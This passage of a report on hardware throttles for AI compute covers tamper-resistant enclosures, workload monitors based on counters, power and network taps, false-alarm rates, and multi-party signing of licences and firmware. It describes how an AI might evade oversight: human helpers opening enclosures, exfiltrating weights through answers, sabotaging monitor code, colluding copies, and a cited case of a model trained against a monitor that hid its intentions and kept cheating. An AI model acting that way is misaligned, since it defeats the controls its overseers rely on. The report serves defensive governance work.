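Sealing the case does little against an AI with only software access, but it matters when the AI works through people on site or when the throttle has to restrain the hardware's owner. What the seal encloses also matters, because the 2025 attacks on enclaves went through the server's memory. The FlexHEG enclosure that Petrie and colleagues describe would also hold the accelerator's memory.

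*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* uses "tamper-proof" only for hardware that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to break. Tamper-resistant hardware is too expensive for some attackers to break, but not for all. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has opened it, and tamper-responsive hardware reacts immediately, for example by erasing its keys.

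### Seals, sensors and keys made from the enclosure

A tamper-evident seal reveals tampering rather than preventing it, so it works only if somebody later inspects it. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing from the monitoring of nuclear materials, which combines seals with round-the-clock video. Data centres already have cameras, and a seal probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so this kind of protection could be ready sooner than the others. Attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be difficult. An AI agent whose human helper needs to tamper with only one board would not face that difficulty.

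A tamper-responsive enclosure usually has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge), and a break changes the reading. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage and sudden temperature changes. Some designs also send radio waves through the enclosure and measure how they reflect, though Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one prototype had used only metal probes. The sensors must work while the machine is unplugged, including during shipping, so they need a battery.

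Once the sensors detect a breach, erasing the keys stops an attacker from using them to sign false reports. But the accelerator may still work, so a throttle that must resist the chip's owner also has to disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. Capacitors could destroy parts of the chip with excess voltage, and manufacturers could add them to existing designs. Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage closes permanently, would have to be part of the chip from the start. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a thin reactive layer that burns the circuits beneath it.

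A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a number from small manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. A PUF enclosure uses differences in the capacitance of its mesh. The device measures them at start-up and computes a key, which it uses to decrypt its other secrets. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that an attack damages the mesh and changes its capacitance, which destroys the key and makes those secrets unrecoverable. The enclosure needs no battery because damage to the mesh destroys the key even if the power is off. While the device is running, the circuit that measures the mesh can also monitor it and delete the key if the readings change.

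Destroying the key disables an accelerator only if the key protects something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker who obtained that firmware once could unlock all the attacker's devices, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Encrypting settings unique to each chip would help only as long as the procedure for finding those settings stayed secret.

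| Protection | What it detects | Speed | Power needed while switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal with inspections | Opening of the case | At the next inspection | None for the seal |
| Mesh and sensors | Breaks in the mesh, abnormal heat, voltage or radiation | About a millisecond | Battery |
| PUF enclosure | Damage that changes the mesh's electrical properties | Seconds to derive the key at start-up; faster with active monitoring | None |

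### FIPS 140 and its highest level

FIPS 140 is a US government standard with four security levels for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that hold keys and perform encryption. Level 1 requires little physical protection, and Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence. At Level 3, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a module must make physical access to its secrets difficult and erase sensitive data if it detects tampering. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes Level 4 as the only level designed for places where nobody can guarantee physical security.

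IBM's 4758, a plug-in encryption card, was the first product to reach Level 4 (Tech Monitor reported the certification). IBM said the card's sensors could detect penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage and extreme temperatures. A current successor, the 4770, responds in two ways. The limits below come from IBM's 2023 security policy for the card.

| Condition | Card stops until conditions return to normal | Card erases its secrets and never works again |
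|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Below 0°C | Below −38°C |
| High temperature | Above 83°C | Above 90°C |
| 5-volt power supply | Below 4.76 or above 5.89 volts | Above 6.28 volts |
| Battery | – | Below 2.4 volts |
| Penetration of the mesh | – | Any that the card detects |

The erasure takes less than a millisecond. It does no physical damage, but it permanently disables the card because the start-up program cannot finish without the erased secrets. A flat battery disables the card just as drilling does, so an accelerator sealed this way could not sit in a warehouse indefinitely.

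A Level 4 certificate applies only to fixed versions of the hardware and firmware, so a monitor whose rules change with a firmware update would need a new validation each time. The levels are qualitative and don't include an estimate of what breaking in would cost. According to NIST (2025), the agencies that issue the certificates have done no reliability testing and give no warranty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests extending Levels 3 and 4 to include side-channel protection and requirements for high-performance chips.

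Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 as a complete enclosure that immediately erases its secrets when someone tampers with it. HashiCorp's partner page, *Private Machines*, describes another of the company's models as the first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4. If that is right, a whole server can be sealed, but neither the R1's certificate nor the 4770's covers an AI accelerator.

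Both certificates belong to an older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. The R1's certificate was due to expire on 23 May 2026, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to the historical list on 22 September 2026, though existing systems may keep using the devices. By 30 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed two versions of the 4770 under review for FIPS 140-3. The change is mostly administrative, since FIPS 140-3 makes few major technical changes and an expired certificate does not make a card weaker.

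A certified card could already hold the monitor's signing key, so someone who opened the server and read its memory would not find it. But an attacker who controlled the monitor's software could still use the card to sign a false permission, because the card only protects the key from theft and cannot check whether a permission is valid.

### The cost of opening one more enclosure

Little is publicly known about how the certified devices detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this is because hardware makers commonly rely on secrecy, which conflicts with FlexHEG's aim of a design that rival states can inspect. They knew of no public break of the IBM or Private Machines devices then on sale, although researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor. The lack of public breaks is weak evidence that the devices would resist a state, since an intelligence service that broke one would be unlikely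 to publish the result. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per additional device is hard to estimate.

That cost determines whether a state could unlock a whole fleet. Suppose an accelerator costs $40,000, each attempt to open its enclosure costs $10,000, and half the attempts succeed. If a failed attempt leaves the accelerator intact, the state can try again, and an unlocked accelerator costs $60,000 on average. If every failure destroys the accelerator, the average is $100,000.

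| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Cost per unlocked accelerator if failures do no damage | Cost if failures destroy the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $140,000 | $500,000 |

These invented figures leave out the state's one-time cost of researching the attack. With these costs, permanent disablement is valuable even if the enclosure is imperfect, because a state that could buy unrestricted chips for $200,000 each would have no reason to open enclosures at $500,000 each. But $500,000 is cheap if the aim is to steal a leading model's weights from one board.

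The microscopes and ion-beam machines used to study and alter chips are getting cheaper, which helps attackers. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the short working life of AI accelerators, about three years, offers some protection. If designers fix known flaws in each new generation, attackers have to start again. The security blocks that Petrie proposes putting inside the chip would also remain in place after someone opened the enclosure.

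### Heat, repairs and the size of the enclosure

An enclosure has to keep tools out while letting heat escape. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so 64 of them could produce about 77 kilowatts. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A barrier around both the chip and the cooler avoids that problem, but it still has to let heat out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensors to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

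Repairs are a harder problem because they require opening an enclosure that would ideally stay sealed. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators, or one for every 1,854 days of work by a single accelerator. Many interruptions need no physical repair, and the last column of this table is based on the assumption that one in ten does.

| Sealed unit | Accelerators inside | Average time between interruptions | Average time between repairs |
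|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 5 years | 51 years |
| Tray | 4 | 15 months | 13 years |
| Rack | 72 | 26 days | 8 months |

On these assumptions, a sealed rack would need about seven repairs in five years. Each repair would give a technician a legitimate reason to open the enclosure, and the technician might be acting for the AI without knowing it. A tray would rarely need a repair, and the operator could replace it whole and send the faulty one to a trusted workshop.

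Petrie and Aarne suggest instead putting spare accelerators in the enclosure and leaving failed ones in place. If each of the seven repairs involved one failed accelerator, the rack would need spares equal to about a tenth of its capacity. Spares are easier to use in Nvidia's NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grids that link Google's AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

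Larger enclosures are still attractive because they are quicker to design. A rack-sized one could follow standard dimensions and would need little help from the chipmaker. But a single breach would expose all 72 accelerators inside, and its larger surface has more room for flaws. Sealing the chip alone forces an attacker to use specialised tools, and the manufacturer can do it early in the supply chain. Any data that leaves the chip then needs encryption, including traffic to memory outside the seal.

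The layers can also be combined. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect model weights, calls for entrances with two sets of doors to stop people from following others in, shielded racks, and accelerators that keep models safe even under physical attack. For the rented accelerators in the running example, a sealed tray in a guarded room looks like the best compromise, because the room makes it harder for a helper to bring in tools and the seal limits what the helper can do in one visit.

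### False alarms and missed tampering

A more sensitive mesh detects more attacks but also reacts more to harmless changes in its surroundings, which *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* calls a dilemma. An accelerator's large temperature swings would presumably make this worse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even a low false-alert rate could cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips.

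Suppose a company has 10,000 individually sealed accelerators, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a year. If every false alarm destroyed the hardware, the company would lose an average of ten accelerators a year, or 0.1%, far fewer than ordinary faults are likely to take out of service. If the chance were 1 in 20, it would lose 500 a year, worth $20 million at $40,000 each. If the company instead sealed whole racks of 72 accelerators, and each rack had the same false-alarm rate as a single accelerator, the average loss would be the same, but each false alarm would destroy all 72.

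Most alarms would probably be false even at the lower rate. If someone tampered with one accelerator every ten years, only about 1% of alarms would be genuine. Destroying an accelerator at every alarm would be worthwhile only if each genuine alarm prevented more than about $4 million of harm, the value of 100 accelerators. One accelerator running without a licence for a few weeks would hardly do that much harm, but the theft of a leading model's weights could do far more.

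A graded response avoids much of this loss. Like IBM's card, the accelerator could pause after a doubtful reading and resume when conditions return to normal. After a clear breach, it should erase its keys at once, because an attacker might need only moments to copy them. If an inspector can reach the site, the accelerator could then wait for an inspection and new keys. The company would lose some working time but keep the hardware. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly report that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop reporting.

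If the owner is a state in open breach of an agreement, no inspector will come, so designers have to make the hardware disable itself permanently when it detects tampering and accept that some false alarms will destroy working devices. They also have to keep the governed AI from controlling cooling and power, since heat and voltage can trigger the same response as drilling into the device.

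## What the monitor can measure and how it decides

The throttle may act on a wrong verdict even if nobody can open the enclosure or forge a signature. Guillotine, the throttling circuits of Ma and Forzani, and Petrie's licensed chip all take that verdict as given. In FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne want authorised parties to be able to update the checks as AI and the rules governing it change. The hardware would then control who may change a check, but the check's accuracy would depend on whoever wrote it.

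### Five kinds of evidence

A monitor for the 64 rented accelerators could draw on five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who or what produces it | How hard it is to falsify | What it reveals about compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared workloads | The operator, or software the agent may control | Easy, unless an inspector repeats a random sample | What the job is supposed to be |
| Memory contents | The accelerator while it runs the job | Depends on the components that carry the reading | Which model and data are loaded |
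| Network traffic | The accelerators and servers, with a separate device to copy it | Hard to alter once copied, but the sender chooses the content | Which machines work together, and what leaves the building |
| Performance counters | Circuits inside the accelerator | Easy for whoever controls the host, unless the reading has a protected path | How much arithmetic the chip does, and roughly how large the model is |
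| Power draw | The chip's circuits, with a separate meter | Hard to forge the reading, easier to change the work behind it | Whether the work resembles what the operator declared |

Memory contents are the most direct evidence of training. A model's weights change during training but not while it answers questions, so comparing two readings taken an hour apart could reveal training. But the monitor would have to read all of the memory, because a training run can leave the original weights unchanged and store its updates elsewhere. Reading all of it would also give the monitor access to the company's most valuable secrets.

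### Performance counters and Wave

Performance counters record how many operations a chip performs and how many bytes it loads. For a language model, both numbers depend on the size of its weight matrices. A matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 weights, at two bytes each, occupies about 8.4 million bytes, and applying it to one token takes about 8.4 million operations. Doubling both dimensions quadruples the bytes and the operations. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to check a model's size from the counters.

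Wave checks whether a model that violates a size limit could explain the readings. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes tests of a minimum size on three Nvidia GPUs, including the H100, with several versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. Checking for a minimum would expose a cloud company that secretly substitutes a smaller, cheaper model. The researchers set the claimed minimum at either 75% of the true size, where reporting a violation is a false alarm, or 125%, where reporting none is a miss.

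A compliance throttle would more often need to enforce a maximum model size. The researchers tested this with 14 cases. In 13 of them, they had rearranged the model's calculations to make it look smaller. They again set the limit a quarter below or above the true size, so the tests don't show how Wave handles a model that is only slightly too large. A size check also can't show what the model is doing, and a small model can break rules too.

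Counters can also be tampered with, which is why Ansari rates them so low. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that to rely on counters, a verifier would need tamper-resistant ways to read them and attested monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

### Power draw

A power meter outside the chip avoids that problem, because its readings do not pass through anything the operator controls. But a power reading does not determine how many operations the chip performed. Over any period,

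energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead,

and the meter measures only the total. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, since operations on shorter numbers use less energy. Even the idle chip drew anywhere from 63 to 96 watts.

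From these ranges they calculated an upper limit on the work a chip could hide from a power reading. If the verifier knows the number format of the declared work but nothing else about its energy use, the limit is 1.16 times all the work the chip could have done in that format. (It can exceed 1 because the chip runs some other formats faster.) A real chip may not reach this limit, but they also constructed a case that hid at least 0.41. If the verifier can repeat the declared work under the same conditions and impose further restrictions, the limit falls to 0.059.

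Whether 5.9% matters depends on the size of the data centre. If the same fraction applied to the 64 accelerators, hidden work would take more than eight years to reach the proposed treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations. In Gloria Z's example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, it would take about 20 days.

Power is better evidence of what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model fitted to the declared work (prefill, decode and idling) flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, in tests that included five ways of disguising it. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and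 raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Earlier detectors learned from examples of training instead. Kimpson reports that two of them reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but that one detected only 43% of training when the training was disguised in a way it had not learned. If a detector learns only the permitted work, its designers don't need to anticipate every disguise.

The drawback is that an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. Undeclared ordinary computing, unrelated to AI, kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The maintenance agent writes and runs new programs every night, and much of this legitimate work would look the same to the monitor. An agreement can require operators to declare every workload, but that requirement suits a company serving one model to customers much better than an agent with an open-ended job.

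The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 64 accelerators with a probe on each would produce about 175 false alarms a day. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the models companies train on thousands of chips. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector, although a capable agent's might.

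The method also depends on recordings that contain only the declared work. If training contaminates them, the monitor can miss hidden training, so a lack of alarms may mean that the monitor is broken. Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag. The recordings should also come from several days, because a detector based on a few minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode on other days.

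### Network taps

A network tap copies traffic without interrupting it. Cankaya explains in *Research Note*, with contributions from Anjay Friedman and Mauricio Baker, that the tap's location determines what it reveals. A tap on the links to the outside world captures users' requests, administrators' commands and the model's answers. A tap on the storage network shows which data and weights the machines load and save. A tap between accelerators captures the intermediate results they exchange during training.

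Taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Far more data moves inside the data centre, where Cankaya estimates that optical taps would cost 0.2% to 1.5% and expects to sample the traffic at random instead of capturing all of it. Optical fibre is easy to tap because a passive splitter can divert part of the light. Tapping the short copper cables inside a rack requires active electronics and the manufacturer's help, and would take at least a year to reach production. Optical taps alone would therefore miss training inside a single rack, as would a guarantee processor on the network card.

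Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that hashes the content of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the data and the inspector receives only the hashes. Later the inspector chooses hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data so that a separate, secure facility can repeat the computation. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. Optical splitters let each side observe the other's equipment, so they don't need a processor that both trust. Nobody has built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

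The gateway is meant to make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the data centre, though it cannot prevent the work itself. This restriction would also hinder an AI trying to copy itself elsewhere. The largest remaining gap is information hidden in a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

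*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives a more reassuring estimate for the checking technique behind that figure. By this estimate, the technique extends the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. The two estimates differ mainly because this one assumes about a terabyte of traffic a day, far less than 200,000 busy GPUs would produce. Limiting the volume of outgoing data therefore matters as much as checking it. The technique also flags bugs, since it detects any answer that differs from what the model should have produced.

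### Exact rules and rules that need judgement

Reliable evidence doesn't settle which work breaks the rules, a question Cankaya and colleagues deliberately leave out. Some rules are exact, such as a limit of 10²⁴ operations per job or a requirement that only a model with a particular hash may run. The monitor checks these by adding up or comparing numbers, so any two correct monitors with the same readings reach the same verdict.

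Enforcing a rule such as "no deception" takes judgement. If the maintenance agent reports that all tests passed but does not mention that it skipped two, it may have lied, made a mistake or thought the two didn't matter. A monitor for this rule would probably be another AI model that scores how deceptive the agent's conduct seems, and someone would have to choose the threshold score that triggers the throttle. A lower threshold would catch more deception but also throttle more honest work.

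A "no training" rule also depends on how training is defined. Kimpson counts a window as training if it contains at least one complete optimiser step, the calculation that updates a model's weights. The power monitor also flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates. Lawyers could argue about whether that run broke the rule, because no model learned anything.

Exact rules have a different weakness, because they usually stand in for something harder to measure. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, provide little information about compliance with more detailed rules. The danger that a given total represents also changes over time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.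 If a government set a limit of 10²⁴ operations, then a year later developers could stay within it and train a model that would have needed between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵ operations when the limit was set. The limit would therefore need lowering even if the operations were counted perfectly.

Barnett describes a plan to restrain AI development that would prohibit large training runs but allow existing models to keep working. Ideally, the plan would use monitors that can distinguish training from inference without being too invasive. If governments didn't trust the monitors, they might demand to see every workload or have the chips switched off.

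### Rice's theorem

No monitor can correctly judge every program against every rule about behaviour. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others do not, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. His proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

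No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will break the rule "never send out the weights". For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P in isolation and sends out the weights if P stops. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P stops, so a perfect checker could determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

Narrow rules avoid this limit. A counter is enough to enforce a cap on operations, because the cap depends on what a chip has done so far, not on what a program would do with every possible input. A program's text can be checked against a list of approved hashes without predicting its behaviour. A checker can also avoid the limit by approving only programs it can prove safe, but it would then reject many harmless ones.

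Rice's theorem allows a monitor to be right about a particular program. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so any question about its behaviour could in principle be answered by following all its possible states, but even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ states. For a rule such as "no deception", the more immediate obstacle is that nobody has a definition precise enough for a checker to apply.

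### Why most throttled jobs may be innocent

As with tamper alarms, most of a monitor's alarms may be false if violations are rare. Suppose one job in 10,000 breaks the rules, and the monitor detects 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent jobs. Out of a million jobs, it then throttles 99 of the 100 that break the rules and 9,999 of the 999,900 that are innocent. About 99% of the throttled jobs are therefore innocent.

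| False-alarm rate | Violations caught per million jobs | Innocent jobs throttled | Innocent share of throttled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Detecting every violation would catch only one more and leave the innocent share at 99%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives as a design goal. Some narrow checks can achieve the 0.01% in the last row, since *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports its main result at that rate. A monitor that has to recognise deception would probably do much worse.

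With the 1% monitor, stopping a job at every alarm makes sense only if a violation is more than about 100 times as harmful as a needless stop. For most rules, one alarm should lead to another check. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, where an anomaly starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

If the operator adds a second check that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, only about half of the jobs that fail both checks are innocent. With a third such check, only about 1% of the jobs that fail all three are innocent. The operator could let a job continue after one alarm, slow it after two and stop it after three.

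The checks have to use different evidence, because three readings from the same power probe would probably repeat the same mistake. For the maintenance agent, the monitor might compare an unusual power reading with the network traffic and then rerun part of the declared work. If the agent may be copying itself elsewhere, the operator should cut its outside connections first, because these checks would take too long.

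The proportion of genuine alarms can also change quickly, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. If a new version of the agent broke the rules in one job in 100, half of the 1% monitor's alarms would be genuine, and the total number of alarms would nearly double, from about 10,100 to 19,800 per million jobs. An unexpected rise of that size would justify a stronger response to each alarm.

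### Gaps in coverage and training against the monitor

A monitor's detection rate applies only to the work it covers. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. If a monitor covers 90% of jobs and detects 99% of the violations in them, it catches 89% of all violations, assuming violations are equally common in the jobs it doesn't cover. It may catch none if an agent can choose to break the rules only in those uncovered jobs.

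Developers can also make a monitor less reliable by training the AI against it. If they penalise the AI whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the AI can avoid the penalty either by following the rules or by breaking them in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and training rewards both equally.

For example, if an agent breaks the rules in 10% of its jobs and the monitor detects 90% of the violations with no false alarms, the monitor raises an alarm on 9% of jobs. If training lowers the alarm rate to 1%, the agent may now break the rules in only about 1.1% of jobs, or it may break them as often as before while the monitor detects only a tenth of the violations.

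In experiments that OpenAI published in 2025, researchers penalised a model for written reasoning that a monitor had flagged. After enough training, the model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

A developer can avoid training a model to evade the monitor by using alarms only to find and investigate violations, not as a training signal. A second monitor kept out of training would help show whether a fall in alarms reflects a fall in violations. Choosing the version of a model that triggers the fewest alarms also favors evasion, though less strongly, because that version may simply be the one whose violations the monitor is worst at detecting. Exact rules are less vulnerable. If the monitor counts operations accurately and covers every accelerator the agent can use, the agent can reduce the count only by computing less.

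## Keys, updates and the people who control them

A monitor that counts every operation correctly still fails if somebody signs an update that raises its limit, because the accelerators would accept the genuine signature. Anyone who can sign licences, approve firmware or certify attestation keys can lift a throttle in the same way, without touching it.

### Who can lift the throttle

| Authority | What a dishonest holder could do | Who holds it in December 2026 |
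|---|---|---|
| Licence signing | Keep any chip running | Nobody, since licensed accelerators are still a proposal |
| Firmware signing | Remove a licence check or monitor that runs as firmware | The chip's manufacturer, such as Nvidia |
| Attestation root keys | Certify false reports about which software is running | Intel, AMD and Nvidia, each for its own chips |
| The list of approved software | Approve an altered monitor | Whoever runs the verifier, such as Meta for its WhatsApp system |
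| The guarantee processor's rules | Loosen a limit | Nobody yet |
| The monitor's own signing key | Tell the accelerators that all is well | Whoever operates the monitor |

A throttle is only as secure as the least secure authority it depends on. If a regulator held the licence key but the licence check ran as firmware, the manufacturer could still remove the check with an update. Petrie's embedded security blocks avoid this because the check is part of the circuit.

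Gloria Z considers the attestation keys the hardest part of enclave hardware to accept. Someone who has a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports about any software without the chip. Rival states would probably not accept a treaty that relied only on manufacturers from one country. Gloria Z suggests involving more keys, so that attestation doesn't depend on trusting a single company, or deriving each key from physical differences between chips. Someone would still have to record which keys belong to genuine chips.

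### Sharing a key among five parties

Petrie recommends keeping licence keys in hardware security modules (certified devices like IBM's encryption card) in guarded rooms, with encrypted backups in several places. These modules prevent people from stealing the keys, but not from misusing them through the proper channel.

Requiring several signatures makes a bad approval harder to obtain. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept an update only if k of n named parties have signed it. In their sample procedure, the processor computes the firmware's hash and checks each signature against a list of authorised signers. It ignores a second signature from the same party and accepts the update once it has counted k valid ones.

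Suppose five parties hold keys for the 64 rented accelerators: a regulator, the chipmaker, the cloud provider, an independent laboratory and an international body. Any three can approve a licence or an update, so an AI that deceives only two of them cannot get either approved. If two parties lose their keys, the other three can still sign, but all three must agree, so any one of them could stop every chip by refusing. If a third key is lost, nobody can issue a licence, and the chips stop when their allowances run out. Before that happens, the three remaining parties should immediately replace the two lost keys, which Petrie and Aarne's scheme permits because an update can change the list of signers.

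The choice of k is a compromise between the risk of theft and the risk of loss. The table assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being lost in a year, and that the five keys fail independently.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few keys remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
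| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

If each party keeps a backup of its key that is as easy to steal or lose as the original, the chance of losing too many keys falls almost to zero, but the chance of a successful theft rises from 0.12% to 0.8%.

The figures also depend on replacing missing keys every year. If nobody replaces them, the chance that a thief has collected three rises to 8% over five years. This is a drawback of the embedded off-switch, because the manufacturer wires the public keys permanently into the chip. That protects them from tampering, but the chip will also go on accepting a stolen key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft frees only one batch. This works only if the thief can't take all the batches' keys from the same place.

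The most doubtful assumption is that the five parties are independent. If they all bought the same model of security module, an AI that found a flaw in it might obtain all five keys. The parties also cannot consider each licence separately, because a large fleet on 12-hour licences can need thousands of signatures a second. Each party would have to let software sign licences automatically, under a policy set by people. An attacker who controlled that software at three of the parties could get licences signed without persuading anyone.

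Updates are rare enough for people to examine each one. Petrie and Aarne would allow approval thresholds to vary by change, such as a simple majority to adjust a setting within a fixed range and a larger majority to replace the whole system. Changing the list of signers should need the highest threshold. Otherwise, three of five signers could replace the other two and then approve anything they liked.

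### Old firmware and refused updates

Rollback protection, which makes a chip refuse older signed firmware, keeps an attacker from reinstalling a release with a known flaw. It also prevents an honest owner from returning to the previous release when a new one turns out to be faulty. To allow that, the signers would have to sign the old code again with a higher version number.

Rollback protection doesn't make anyone install a new release. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough if the hardware only reports how a chip was used, because the report states which rules the hardware checked. But a throttle has to enforce new rules on operators who would rather keep the old ones. Petrie and Aarne would therefore write a minimum version number into each licence, and the guarantee processor would block the accelerator if the processor's own version were lower.

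The length of the licence then determines how long an operator can ignore an update. With three-month licences, an AI could keep exploiting a flaw for up to three months after the signers approved a repair. If the processor measures time in clock cycles, an operator could also leave chips idle and save the old licence for later, though usage reports might reveal this. Frequent licence renewal is difficult for data centres that avoid outside connections. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so that licences can enter without data leaving by the same route.

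### What the signers can inspect

Five signatures add little if all five parties sign a file that one company sent them. With a reproducible build, each party could check the file against its published source. Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are still unusual, because the result often depends on details of the build machine. A common alternative is a trusted build service that signs a statement linking the file to its source, but all five parties would then depend on that service.

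A public log would also make it harder to hide a signed update. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can prove a party signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that it did *not* sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. A government could therefore press three parties into approving a special version for one customer, and the others might never learn of it. If chips accepted only updates with proof of an entry in a public log, the special version would at least leave a public trace.

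The circuit that checks the signatures also needs inspection. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the key and circuitry on which a chip's other guarantees depend. OpenTitan began as a design for a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a block that chipmakers can build into a larger processor. Gloria Z writes that open designs like these have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks, but that manufacturing and supply chains remain opaque. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design. An open design lets rival states check the same circuit for backdoors, but they still have to agree on whose public keys go into it.

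### When AI writes the monitor

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a governed system or a closely related model may help write or review the system's monitor. The maintenance agent looks after the company's software, which could include the monitor. If it introduced a flaw into the monitor's source code and nobody noticed, the authorized signers would sign the resulting program, and the agent would not need to steal a key. A reproducible build would only confirm that the program matched the flawed source.

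The flaw could also be accidental. Suppose a reviewer misses one serious flaw in five. Two reviewers who make their mistakes independently will together miss one in 25, but two copies of the same model may overlook the same flaws and still miss one in five. Likewise, if three of the five signing parties ask the same AI model to examine each update, their three signatures amount to only one review.

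There is little direct evidence on whether a model would sabotage a monitor on behalf of a related model. UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage when it tested four frontier models on research tasks, but Anthropic has published cases in which a model protected another model against a user's instructions.

AI control research, which looks for safeguards that work even if a model tries to defeat them, has studied a similar division of roles. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested ways to solve programming problems without ever accepting a solution that contained a hidden flaw. They used GPT-4 as a capable but untrusted programmer and GPT-3.5 as a weaker but trusted one, with a small amount of human help. In one arrangement, GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious GPT-4's code looked and rewrote the suspicious parts. In another, a second copy of GPT-4 reviewed the first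 copy's work, with measures to stop the two from colluding. Both did much better than simple baselines.

The experiment shows that a related model can be a useful reviewer if someone guards against collusion, but it used short problems and models that are now old. The first arrangement also depends on a trusted model that can recognise suspicious code, which becomes harder as the gap in ability between the two models grows.

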